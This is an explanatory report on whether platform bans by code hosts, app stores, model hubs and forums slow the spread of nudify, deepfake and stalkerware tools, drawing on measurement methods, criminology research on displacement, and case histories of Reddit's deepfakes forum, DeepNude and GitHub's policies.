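# Do platform bans slow the spread of open-source misuse tools?

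## What platform bans are and how their effect is measured

A platform ban is a rule against a certain kind of tool or community on a website, code host, app store or model hub, together with the enforcement of that rule. Platforms have used such bans since at least 2018 against software that people use to harm others. The research often covers nudify apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image, and stalkerware, which secretly monitors another person's phone. Many such tools are open-source, meaning anyone may read, copy and change the code, or they run on AI models that anyone may download. A company that removes its own copy cannot control copies elsewhere, which makes the effect of a ban hard to judge.

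A ban is broader than a takedown, which removes a single item, such as a repository, app, model or website. A company can take items down without having a general rule, or have a general rule and hardly enforce it. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reported that in April 2026 both companies still offered apps that make sexualized images of people without their consent, although their policies prohibited such apps. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described a similar gap at Hugging Face, the largest of the model hubs, where people publish and download AI models. Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without explicit consent, but it was hosting dozens of models built to produce pornographic images of female celebrities. If a study finds that a ban had little effect, the cause may therefore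 be weak enforcement rather than a bad rule.

### Who can ban a tool

Several companies usually stand between the author of a harmful tool and its victims, and each of them can refuse to take part. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, mapped these intermediaries for AI-generated intimate images, working from more than a hundred sources in research, journalism, law and advocacy. Their map has eleven kinds of technology in five roles:

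- **Creation:** training datasets, AI models, and the apps or websites that put a model within reach of ordinary users.
- **Distribution:** the channels through which people share the finished images.
- **Proliferation and discovery:** communities that teach the craft, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores.
- **Infrastructure:** developer platforms, which include code hosts and model hubs, and "critical service providers" such as web hosts.
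- **Monetization:** payment processors.

A ban takes away something different at each of these points.

| Who acts | What the ban takes away | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | The community, with its guides and its members' help | The members, and the software they already have |
| Code host | The repository, with its code and documentation | Copies on users' machines and at other addresses |
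| App store | The listing, the search result and future updates | The app on phones that already have it |
| Model hub | The model's page and file | Downloaded copies and uploads elsewhere |
| Search engine | An easy route to the tool | The tool, at the same address |
| Advertising network | Paid traffic | The tool and everyone who already knows of it |
| Payment processor | One way of charging customers | Free use and other ways of paying |
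| Web host | The servers on which a site runs | An operator who can look for another host |

The companies at the bottom of the table can affect more tools at once than the others can, because many tools depend on the same few suppliers. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify websites by the news outlet Indicator, in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them and Google supplied the sign-in button on 53. Operators can switch suppliers, though. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, reviewed earlier research on payment and advertising pressure and found limited deterrent effects. Sites moved to fringe advertising networks, or to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment processors withdrew. Enforcement can also be partial. The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta removed ads and disabled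 accounts during one investigation of nudify advertising, but parts of the network stayed live.

Much of this software has both legitimate and harmful uses, so a platform has to decide which projects to ban. The code host GitHub asked for comments, in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), on a rule that would cover such tools "while protecting valuable research". Under its later *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, a project breaks the rules if it is designed for making sexually explicit media of people without their consent, or if it encourages or suggests that use. GitHub judges this from context, including a project's configuration, marketing, documentation and outside links, and the support its maintainers give. The same face-swapping code can therefore break the rule in one repository and pass in another with a blander description. Google's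 *Developer Program Policy* (2020) instead defines stalkerware by behaviour, as code that collects or transmits personal data from a phone without adequate notice or consent and shows no persistent notification. Anyone counting banned tools before and after either kind of rule has to check whether the tools disappeared or were only relabelled.

### Downloadable tools and hosted services

A downloadable tool runs on the user's machine and keeps working after the source disappears, while a hosted service runs on its operator's servers and stops for everyone when the operator shuts down. Hugging Face hosts models for download and also lets users run them in a web browser through a feature called Spaces, according to a letter to the company that the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published in July. If Hugging Face deletes a Space, people who relied on it lose the tool that day,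 but if it deletes a model file, everyone who already downloaded the file still has it.

In practice the two kinds overlap. Some phone apps do little more than display a website, so removing the app leaves the service running. The operator of a hosted service may be running a downloadable model, and can then reopen under a new name with the same file. How often this happens is unknown because, according to Ding and colleagues, nobody has yet studied which models the nudify apps use. A single model can also have several interfaces. In January 2026 the social network X restricted its Grok chatbot, which users had been prompting for sexualized images of real people, to paying subscribers. Journalists found that free users could still reach the same image generator through Grok's own website and mobile app.

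Copies of downloadable tools go by several names, and a takedown affects each differently.

A *fork* is a copy of a project that another user keeps on the same code host. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, which covers copyright complaints, says that the company does not automatically disable forks when it disables the parent repository, because they belong to other users who may have changed them. The complainant has to list the forks to be disabled. If the network contains more than a hundred repositories, GitHub may disable all of them, provided the complainant swears that they reviewed a representative number and believe all or most of the repositories infringe. Abuse complaints go through other channels, but the copyright policy shows that removing a project and removing its forks are separate steps.

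A *mirror* is a copy of a file or project at another address, beyond the first host's control. *Sideloading* means installing a phone app from outside the official store. Android has long allowed it. Apple's guidelines now refer to alternative distribution in "some markets and certain platforms", according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that logs changes to company policies.

Three more terms apply to AI models. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are available. An *adapter*, often called a LoRA, is a small add-on file that gives such a model a new subject or behaviour, such as a particular woman's face. The adapter does nothing without the base model, but the base model has many innocent uses, so a hub will often delete the adapter and keep the base model. A *compressed copy*, or quantized model,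 stores the same parameters with less precision so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Third parties often make and upload these copies, and taking down the original does not remove them.

### Findability, acquisition, use and harm

People who call a ban a success or a failure may mean any of four outcomes: whether someone looking for the tool can still find it, how many people obtain it, how many use it, and how much harm follows.

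A hypothetical case shows how much these measures can differ. A code host carries a face-swapping tool that 1,000 people download each month. In a typical month, 2,000 people use it, and together they make fake sexual images of 800 victims. The host disables the repository. Searching the site no longer turns up the tool, so the ban is a complete success as measured by findability. Downloads fall to 300 a month, all from mirrors. But 1,800 people still run their own copies, and one of them opens a website where anyone can upload a photo and pay for a fake image. The site draws 2,500 customers a month who could never have installed the software themselves. The number of users has therefore risen to 4,300 a month, and if the new users behave like the old ones, the number of victims rises from 800 to 1,720.

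The outcomes that matter most are also the hardest to observe. Anyone can repeat a search, and download counts are often public, but those counts miss copies that people share directly and count a person who downloads twice as two people. The operator of a hosted service can see every request, while a downloadable tool on a private computer leaves no central record. Researchers therefore measure use indirectly, for example by counting posts in a forum where people share the results. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts and contributors, which includes people who upload or request fakes but not the larger number who only look.

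Researchers mostly have to rely on surveys to learn about harm. George Mason University surveyed 557 teenagers in the United States, and more than half said they had used nudification tools to make at least one image of themselves or others, according to Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026). More than a third reported being victims. The first figure is not a count of abuse, because it includes images that teenagers made of themselves. A single survey also cannot show whether a ban changed anything, because that would require asking the same questions before and after the ban. App stores do not control every route to these services. Chad Steel, who led the survey, said that many teenagers already know how to reach them through messaging apps or directly on the web.

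### What each kind of study can show

A **case history** reconstructs one ban from news reports, archived pages and the platform's own statements. It is good evidence that members of a closed forum can regroup within a week, for example, or that strangers can repost deleted code, but it gives little idea of how often this happens or how many users follow. Case histories also tend to over-represent failed bans, because there is little to write about when a tool falls out of use after its removal.

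A **before-and-after count** compares the level of one measure, such as weekly posts or downloads, before and after the ban. It shows the size of the change but not how much of it the ban caused, because other events in the same weeks could also have affected the measure.

Growth is the main difficulty in measuring a ban's effect. Suppose a forum for fake images has 1,000 posts a month and is growing by 10 per cent a month. Without a ban, it would reach about 1,770 posts a month after six months. If it reaches 1,400 with a ban, a simple count shows a rise of 40 per cent, even though the ban has cut activity by about a fifth from what it would have been. AI image tools have become better, cheaper and easier to use while platforms have been banning them, so nearly every raw count in this field rises. A rise after a ban could therefore mean that the ban worked, did nothing or made matters worse.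 To tell which, researchers need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the ban.

A **synthetic control** supplies one by building a stand-in from groups that the ban did not touch. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used the method on three websites after a US bill against such images passed the House of Representatives and a large deepfake site closed a week later. They compared the sections for fake sexual images with sections for other kinds of pornography on the same sites. The method looks for a weighted mix of the comparison groups, with no negative weights and a total weight of one, that tracked the affected group closely before the event. Afterwards the mix serves as the forecast:

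estimated effect = observed posts − (weight A × posts in group A + weight B × posts in group B + …)

Suppose the best mix is 60 per cent group A and 40 per cent group B. If group A later has 500 posts a week and group B has 1,000, the forecast is 700 posts a week. If the observed number is 900, the estimated effect is 200 extra posts a week.

To judge whether such a gap could be chance, the researcher runs a placebo test, repeating the calculation for each comparison group as if the event had affected that group instead. For each run, the researcher divides the forecast's squared error after the event by its squared error before, then ranks these ratios. If the affected group has the largest ratio out of 50, the p-value is 1 in 50, or 0.02. With fewer groups, the lowest possible p-value is higher. On one of the three websites only ten groups were usable, so the lowest possible p-value was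 0.10.

The forecast is reliable only if three assumptions hold. The event must not affect the comparison groups, the mix of those groups must fit well before the event, and the earlier relationship between the groups must continue afterwards, with no sudden break in any of them. The third assumption is the most fragile for AI tools. If a better image generator comes out in the same month, it will increase the number of fakes without changing other genres, and the calculation will count the difference as an effect of the ban. Displacement, in which activity moves to another place or tool instead of stopping, is a further problem. Even a well-measured rise on the sites that receive the newcomers does not show whether total activity went up or down, because the total must also account for the activity lost from the closed site.

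In a **store audit**, researchers search an app store as an ordinary customer would, then test the apps they find. For *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's and Google's stores for obvious terms, checked whether the apps could undress people in photos, and noted where the stores' own ads and autocomplete suggestions pointed to more of them. An audit gives direct evidence of how easy the apps are to find and how well the store enforces its rules. But it describes only one moment, so without an earlier audit for comparison, researchers can't tell whether the rule had already greatly reduced the number of such apps.

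Audits also miss apps that show only harmless content when tested. **Code analysis**, which involves taking an app apart and watching what it exchanges with its server, can catch some of these. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED investigation of a network of more than 400 connected domains and apps, many of which posed as everyday services such as language lessons. After each download, the app contacted a server, which replied with an instruction to show either the explicit or the harmless version. The explicit version was apparently triggered in some cases by arriving through a particular advertisement, so an auditor who found the app through the store's search could easily have judged it harmless. Code analysis can show what a program is able to do and link apparently separate apps to one operator, but it can't show how many people use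 the hidden function.

A **hub census** counts all the models on a hub that fit a description, usually based on their names, tags and accompanying text, and often adds up their download counts. Hubs are so large that the counting has to be automated. AI Forensics, a non-profit research organisation, reported that Hugging Face had over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026. A census can track the size of a category before, during and after a ban, but its accuracy depends on the labels. Uploaders who know the rules can choose vaguer labels, and the census doesn't count copies that have left the hub.

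Files are also a poor guide to how people use them. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics examined widely used Spaces and set up some of its own, which let it look at requests. It classed 73 per cent of the requests it monitored as sexual, and 83 per cent of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. These figures cover only traffic to the Spaces it monitored, not Hugging Face as a whole.

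## How removal could slow spread, and how copying could undo it

A platform ban may slow a tool's spread just by making the tool harder to get, even if it remains available. Someone who used to find a face-swapping program with one search must now work out where it went, decide whether the copy is safe to run, and install it without the guide that disappeared with the repository. Some people give up at each step, and those with only a passing interest probably give up soonest.

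### Friction and signals

Suppose 1,000 people a month look for such a tool, of whom 900 are curious and 100 are determined. A ban adds three steps, and at each one a curious person continues with probability 0.5 and a determined person with probability 0.95. About 113 curious and 86 determined people get through, so the number of users falls by four-fifths. Harm may fall by much less. If each determined user makes ten fake images and each curious user makes one, the number of images falls by only about half, because most of the people the ban deters would have made just one image each.

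Chinese internet censorship offers evidence that a modest obstacle can stop most people. Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described much of it as a tax on information, which people can avoid by spending time or money. The Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites. A virtual private network (VPN) gets round it, but surveys found that only 3 to 5 per cent of urban residents used one. Location data from Twitter, which China blocks, showed about as many regular users in mainland China as in Hong Kong, although the mainland had around 100 times as many people online. Many survey respondents who knew about circumvention but didn't use it said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too troublesome, and very few mentioned fear. People who did get round the firewall were younger, richer, better educated and more interested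 in politics than those who didn't.

The Chinese figures show that friction can work, but we can't use them to estimate the effect of software bans. A code host has far less power than a government that controls a national network, and people who want to make fake nudes of a classmate may be more motivated than people who want to read a foreign website.

Bans may also change what people think is acceptable. This idea is part of situational crime prevention, an approach in criminology that tries to make settings less inviting to offenders rather than change the offenders themselves. Its methods include raising the effort and risk of a crime, reducing the reward, and removing excuses. *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a factsheet from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, describes online warning banners that make offenders feel more at risk or remove the excuse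 of not having known the rule. In *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) expect websites that enforce their terms to encourage compliance, much as clear signs do in a building. A teenager who finds a nudify app in an official store could reasonably assume that the app is allowed.

A ban works as a signal only if people notice it, though, and that can remove one advantage of friction. Roberts found that friction provoked little backlash partly because people didn't notice it; only half of the urban internet users in one survey knew that the Great Firewall existed. A host that quietly drops a tool from its search results adds friction without sending a signal, while a host that announces the ban also tells people that the tool exists.

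### Removing copies that keep returning

Copying is the most obvious way for a ban to fail, and a simple model shows how far faster removal can help. Let *u* be the number of new copies that people upload each week, and let *r* be the probability that moderators remove any given copy in a week. Then:

copies next week = copies this week × (1 − r) + u

The number of copies online stops changing at u/r, when removals equal uploads. With 20 uploads a week (u) and a weekly removal probability (r) of 0.1, it settles at 200. If moderators raise the probability to 0.5, the number falls from 200 to 120 after one week, 80 after two and 45 after five, and eventually settles at 40. But it never reaches zero while people keep uploading. Even if moderators removed every copy within a week of its appearance, the latest 20 would still be online.

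Extra effort also has less effect as enforcement improves. Raising *r* from 0.1 to 0.2 removes 100 copies from the long-run total, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 removes about seven. At that point discouraging uploaders is more useful, since halving *u* always halves the total. But if anger about the ban increased uploads from 20 to 100 a week, the total at *r* = 0.5 would return to 200, cancelling the whole gain from faster removal.

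The model treats uploads as arriving at a constant rate and all copies as equally easy to catch. But some uploaders tire, others upload more out of spite, and moderators probably find prominent copies sooner than obscure ones. The result would also change if hosts shared digital fingerprints of a file and blocked it at upload, which would reduce *u* as well as raise *r*, although an altered copy might evade the block. The model also counts copies instead of users. A skilled user needs only one working copy and may be no worse off with 40 available than with 200, while a beginner who looks only at the first page of search results may find none.

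A second model asks how likely a tool is to disappear altogether. Suppose there are *n* copies in different places, each host removes its copy with probability *p*, and the hosts act independently. The chance that every copy goes is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or pⁿ. For p = 0.9:

| Copies | Chance that all disappear | Average number left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.5 |
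| 20 | 12% | 2 |

In the last row, the tool survives in nearly nine cases out of ten even though each host has a 90 per cent chance of removing its copy. Each removal would need about a 97 per cent chance of success to give even odds of eliminating all 20 copies. For language models with their safety training removed, researchers can roughly estimate *n* because model hubs list many of the copies publicly.

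The model's weak assumption is that each copy is removed independently of the others. If one company hosted all 20 copies and would delete either all of them or none, the chance of complete removal would be 90 per cent again. If just one copy sat with a host that ignores every request, the chance would be zero. The model also leaves out new uploads, copies on private computers and differences in users' skill. If the two surviving copies are on sites that only an experienced user would find, the ban may still have put the tool beyond most people's reach, even though it failed to eliminate it.

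### Substitutes and publicity

People who can't get one tool may use another. Roberts thinks so few Chinese internet users evaded the firewall partly because they had attractive domestic websites to use instead. Substitutes help a ban when they are harmless. Someone who wanted a face-swapping program for film parodies may be content with an app that blocks nudity. But for someone who wants a fake nude of a particular person, the only substitute is another tool that can make one, so taking down one program achieves little if five similar programs remain.

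Sudden removal can also teach people to get round restrictions. When China abruptly blocked Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, use of Instagram from the mainland fell. But Roberts believes the block also led people to download millions of VPNs, and use of Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia from China then grew. The effort was worthwhile because people were in the habit of using Instagram. The equivalent for image tools would be a customer of a closed nudify website who learns to run a model at home and then no longer depends on any website.

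A ban can also backfire by publicizing the tool. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued over an aerial photograph of her house in an online archive of the Californian coast. According to *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015), people had downloaded the photograph six times before the lawsuit, including twice by her own lawyers. Within a month of the publicity, the count passed 420,000. People now use "Streisand effect" for any attempt at suppression that spreads what it was meant to suppress. Publicity can also prompt people to make more copies. When the US government pressed internet companies to cut off WikiLeaks in 2010, activists set up hundreds of mirrors.

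*Exploring the Streisand Effect*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three reasons why censoring something can draw attention to it. Censorship is interesting in itself, it suggests that the hidden thing is worth having, and it offends people. Misuse tools probably differ from political documents mainly in how much offense their removal causes. Few people will publicly defend a program that makes fake nude images of classmates, but a ban on software with respectable uses can rally many developers against it, as GitHub's removal of the video downloader youtube-dl did in 2020. Even without public sympathy, removal can still suggest that a tool is worth having, because would-be abusers may take a ban as a sign that it works.

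Famous cases are weak evidence of how often this happens. Jansen and Martin point out that the powerful side usually prevails and that backfires attract notice because they are surprising. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) provides a better measure. It compares changes in the lending of the 25 titles that American schools and libraries had banned most often with changes for similar books that nobody had banned, using the fact that bans began at different times in different states. Lending of the banned books rose by 12 per cent relative to the others, and by 11.2 per cent even in states without bans. Books by lesser-known authors accounted for all of the increase, and books that attracted more attention on Twitter gained more.

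This effect is much smaller than Streisand's, and it comes from the most prominent bans, so the average ban presumably has a smaller one. The bans were also local, so most readers could still borrow the book elsewhere, and the study can't show what a nationwide ban would do. A ban by one code host is like a local book ban if other hosts still carry the tool. The result for lesser-known authors suggests that announcing a ban publicly would boost an obscure tool the most and do little for one that everyone interested already knows about.

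### The displacement share

Displacement can be partial, so it helps to have a number for it. The displacement share is the rise in activity elsewhere divided by the fall at the banned place:

displacement share = rise elsewhere ÷ fall at the banned place

A share of 0 means that none of the lost activity reappeared. At 0.5, half of it reappeared, so the total fell by the other half. At 1, the ban only moved the activity, and above 1, it increased the total. If a forum loses 800 posts a month and other sites gain 1,000 as a result, the share is 1.25 and the total has grown by 200 posts a month.

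Both the rise and the fall should be measured against what would have happened without the ban. Suppose a forum drops from 1,000 posts a month to 200 while posts elsewhere go from 500 to 900. The raw share is 400 ÷ 800, or 0.5. But if similar communities that the ban did not affect grew by 20 per cent over the same period, the forum would have had 1,200 posts without the ban and the other sites 600. The fall is then 1,000, the rise is 300, and the share is 0.3.

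Criminologists make the same adjustment with the weighted displacement quotient, which Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced for crime that moves between areas. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives it as:

WDQ = (Dₐ/Cₐ − D_b/C_b) ÷ (Rₐ/Cₐ − R_b/C_b)

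*R* is the number of crimes in the area where police acted, *D* the number in the surrounding buffer area and *C* the number in a comparison area, with *b* for before and *a* for after. With the forum's figures, the quotient is −0.3, which is the displacement share with its sign reversed. A quotient below −1 means that displacement was larger than the gain. A positive quotient means that crime also fell in the buffer area, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

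Neither measure accounts for how harmful the displaced activity is. If half of a forum's members move to a site with no moderators and each of them then does twice as much harm, the displacement share is 0.5 but the ban has not reduced the total harm. Displaced activity can also become less harmful if the new site is so small that fewer people see the images.

### What criminologists found

Street crime does not usually just move round the corner. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention and concluded that displacement was the exception. Many evaluations looked for more than one kind, so the review covers several hundred separate checks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, reproduces the breakdown:

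| What changed | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The percentages agree with the underlying counts, although the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* gives the total as 574. Two reviewers saw evidence consistent with displacement in 26 per cent of the checks, which does not mean that 26 per cent of the prevented crime moved. The overall effect could be calculated for only 13 of the studies, and in those, displacement was on average smaller than the gain. The evidence most relevant to software bans is also thin, because switching to a different tool is a change of method, and only 49 of the checks were for that kind of displacement.

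Later reviews mostly agree that measures against crime in one place do not push much of it elsewhere. *Crime, place, policy, and politics* (Abt, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular locations and found no substantial displacement to nearby areas. One of those reviews, from 2019, covered 65 studies of extra policing at crime hot spots, 27 of them randomised trials, and found signs that nearby areas benefited. Another looked at neighbourhoods and whole cities and found displacement uncommon, but none of its 33 studies was randomised.

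CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, which covers research published up to March 2021, reports that 38 of 69 studies, or 55 per cent, found some displacement. This is compatible with the earlier, lower figure of 26 per cent because CREST counted a study if it found any displacement, while Guerette and Bowers counted each check separately. Of the 33 studies that looked for a diffusion of benefits, 30 found it. CREST also warns that many of the studies can't establish whether the intervention caused the change.

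A very large experiment in Bogotá gives more reason for doubt. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Crime fell modestly on the treated streets but moved nearby, especially property crime. The results rule out a reduction in total crime of more than about 2 per cent. One city can't overturn the other reviews, but random assignment on this scale deserves more weight than a typical before-and-after evaluation. The experiment shows that displacement can offset most of a small reduction in crime.

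### Why files may behave differently

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether offenders move depends on their motivation, their familiarity with other places and methods, and the available opportunities. A casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security. People who offend for money are more likely to look for another target. By this reasoning, the operators of paid nudify services should relocate readily, while many of their customers should stop using them.

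The barriers that keep street crime from moving elsewhere are weaker for software. A burglar has to leave one district to work in another, whereas a file can be on several hosts at once and takes almost no effort to copy. Distance also matters less, because a user may find another host with a single search. Ife and colleagues argue that researchers need a new definition of place before they apply criminology's methods online, and they propose describing a "cyberplace" by its location, state and function. For a user, two websites with the same function can be close together even if their servers are on different continents.

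A determined minority also matters more with software than with burglary, because one persistent programmer can enable thousands of others by reposting a tool or turning it into a website that requires no skill. A removal that stops 99 per cent of users may therefore fail if someone in the remaining 1 per cent makes the tool easy for everyone else to get and use.

Even when a copy of the tool is free, a user still has to hear of the new address, trust a file from a stranger and get it to run, and a ban can make each of these steps harder. Researchers will also find it harder to see where the activity went. Police can count crimes in the next street, but people who leave a public forum may move to private chat groups, and researchers would then see that they had left but not where they had gone.

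## Case histories of code removed from Reddit and GitHub

In February 2018, Reddit banned its deepfakes community, where people made fake sexual images. The ban is an early and unusually well-documented case of a platform closing such a community. Most later cases concern GitHub, because developers had moved the software there. News reports usually recorded what disappeared and what came back, but researchers measured activity before and after the ban only in the Reddit case.

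### Reddit's deepfakes community, 2018

An anonymous member of r/deepfakes, a user-run forum on Reddit, posted the first widely available program for swapping faces in videos. By December 2017 the forum was known for fake pornography of real people. Before Reddit acted, the image host Gfycat began deleting the clips, and the chat service Discord closed a channel where people shared them. The security company Sophos reported that Reddit users were already discussing where else to upload their work. Reddit then closed the forum, which had existed for about two months.

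Eight days later a dedicated website called MrDeepfakes opened. It mainly hosted fake pornography, but it also had a forum where members posted requests and swapped technical advice and collections of face images. In *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023) collected about 26,000 posts from that forum and compared them with an archive of the subreddit. From the start of 2020 to August 2021 the forum averaged 724.5 posts a month, ranging from 550 to 953. That average was about 9.5 per cent of the subreddit's total for January 2018, its busiest month, which implies the subreddit had roughly 7,600 posts that month.

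At face value, activity fell by 7,600 posts a month in one place and rose by about 725 in another, a displacement share of roughly 0.1. The true share could be quite different. In January 2018 the technology was new and in the news, so activity might have dropped even without a ban, which would make the share higher. But the subreddit was only two months old and might have kept growing, which would make the share lower. Timmerman and colleagues also counted posts at only one destination, although they knew of several Discord groups and a busy, mainly Russian-speaking Telegram group.

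Post counts are also a poor guide to audience size. By November 2023, MrDeepfakes held about 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views, according to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024). No comparable figure exists for the subreddit, so it isn't clear whether the audience grew after the ban. But a forum with a tenth of the subreddit's discussion was enough to support a site with a very large audience.

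Members thought the bans had hurt the community. One wrote in August 2018 that it had lost many people after Reddit, Gfycat, Twitter, Discord and Pornhub all acted against it, and doubted that it would survive another round of bans. Another member credited the press with bringing in 100,000 people. Neither had any way of counting, but both could be right, since publicity could have attracted people whom the bans then drove away.

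The people who stayed became wary of other platforms. When someone set up a new Discord server, others predicted that Discord would soon ban it, and many came to see MrDeepfakes as the only safe place to talk. One member whose internet provider had blocked the site decided to pay for a VPN every month. This loyalty left the community dependent on a single website. It closed in 2025 after a service provider cut it off, as 404 Media reported in *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*.

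Timmerman and colleagues call the outcome a cautionary tale about blanket bans, because the new site, MrDeepfakes, combined technical help with a marketplace for pornography. The ban doesn't fully explain that mixture, since 49 per cent of the archived threads on the subreddit already concerned technical matters and another 18 per cent were requests for particular content. MrDeepfakes, however, developed a growing market for paid commissions, in which 98.5 per cent of the demand was for pornography made without the subject's consent. It is unclear whether Reddit would have tolerated such a market.

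### DeepNude, 2019

DeepNude was an app that turned photos of women into fake nudes. The free version put a watermark over the image, and the $50 version stamped "FAKE" in a corner. The news site Motherboard reported on the app in June 2019, and its maker withdrew it after a public outcry. It had been on sale for four days, according to Cisco's *DeepNude is back*. The maker conceded that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high" and predicted that copies would circulate anyway.

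After DeepNude was withdrawn, people who had already downloaded the app quickly made their own versions and uploaded the code to GitHub, where others downloaded it. GitHub had removed these copies by 9 July, within about two weeks of the app's withdrawal. GitHub had no rule about deepfake tools at the time. Thalen (2019), in *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos*, reported that the company cited its general guideline against pornographic content, and that the apps kept spreading elsewhere online. Thalen gave no figures for that spread, so it is unclear from the story how many people obtained a copy after GitHub acted.

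GitHub removed open-source versions of DeepNude because people complained. Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* quotes the company's statement, "We do not proactively monitor user-generated content," and adds that GitHub does investigate reports of abuse. A host that relies on reports will remove notorious projects quickly but may never look at obscure ones.

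A general face-swapping project stayed on GitHub throughout. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) contrast its treatment with DeepNude's. They argue that the face-swapping project's developers clearly understood that people would use it in problematic ways, and that some even created anonymous accounts to work on it, which is unusual on GitHub because programmers normally want credit for contributing to a popular project. But the software could swap any face into any video, whereas DeepNude worked only on pictures of women and had only one purpose. GitHub's swift removal of DeepNude therefore left more flexible software available to anyone prepared to learn it.

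### Pressure short of removal

Short of disabling a project, GitHub can leave it out of recommendations, require visitors to log in, show a warning that they must click through, or block access from one country. *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* (Tucker, Coogan and Pace, 2024) describes these as ways of limiting a project's visibility or adding friction. GitHub cannot delete a line of someone's code or hide a single file, so it has to persuade the owner to make such changes.

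For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven developers, moderators and users of a deepfake project. After press reports linked the project to nonconsensual pornography, Google dropped it from search results, GitHub put it behind a login wall and Discord banned some of its members. In response, the project's leaders published a statement against unethical uses, worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussion threads, and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would lift the login wall.

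In response to the pressure, the project's leaders began refusing to help anyone who wanted to make pornography and banning people who asked. This may have put off some beginners, who often need help to get such software running, but it didn't stop people who could manage alone. One leader still came across pornographic uses in the program's crash reports, and chose to ignore them because the reports helped improve the software.

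Most of the interviewees who discussed removal expected it to fail. One said that if GitHub deleted the code, everyone would still have it on their computers and newcomers would easily find it on the dark web. Another recalled that the code for a music pirates' tool spread widely after GitHub took it down. These interviewees had a stake in keeping the project online, and they were guessing. One participant, however, thought that limits built into the program itself would stop many people who want to make pornography, because they "just want the end result", but would not stop very good programmers.

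The leaders also felt singled out because, as far as they could see, a rival deepfake project had faced no such restrictions, even though its GitHub page linked to a pornographic site with a help forum. GitHub began addressing such links in 2024, after two disputes over legitimate software had made it more careful about removals.

### The disputes over youtube-dl and exploit code

In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America complained to GitHub, alleging that the video downloader youtube-dl broke a US law against tools that circumvent copy protection. GitHub took the program down. Developers protested that it circumvented nothing and that archivists, teachers, journalists and people with disabilities relied on it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sent GitHub a technical explanation of how the program worked, while the program's maintainer dealt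 with test examples that referred to copyrighted works. GitHub then restored it. Tucker and colleagues say GitHub now puts every circumvention complaint through both legal and technical review.

The second dispute was about exploit code, which takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Security researchers publish it to prove that a flaw is real and to test defences, but criminals can use the same code to break in. GitHub proposed new rules in 2021 and took comments for 30 days. The final version expressly allows exploits that demonstrate a flaw, along with other dual-use security tools, but forbids using GitHub for active attacks such as malware campaigns. It also introduced a way to appeal removals.

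Removing code can do damage even when part of it is malicious. In March 2024 an engineer found a backdoor hidden in xz, a compression library used in popular versions of the Linux operating system. GitHub disabled the project and blocked both of its maintainers, one of whom turned out to be innocent. This protected people who might have downloaded the bad versions, but it also hindered researchers investigating the attack. GitHub soon unblocked the innocent maintainer, who later put the project back online. Other programs often depend on shared code like this, so removing it can break software whose authors had nothing to do with the problem. Far fewer programs depend on a deepfake program than on a compression library, so the argument for leaving a deepfake program up is weaker.

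### GitHub's 2024 rule on deepfake tools

In April 2024, GitHub proposed a rule on deepfakes that followed its approach to exploit code. The rule would bar projects whose purpose was to fake intimate images of people without their consent or to spread disinformation with faked media. It would also bar projects that encouraged such uses or even "suggest in any way" that people try them. GitHub cited the year's elections, several prominent cases of fake intimate images and a wave of proposed laws. It also said that publishing code always has some educational value, so it would distinguish harmful projects from legitimate general-purpose ones.

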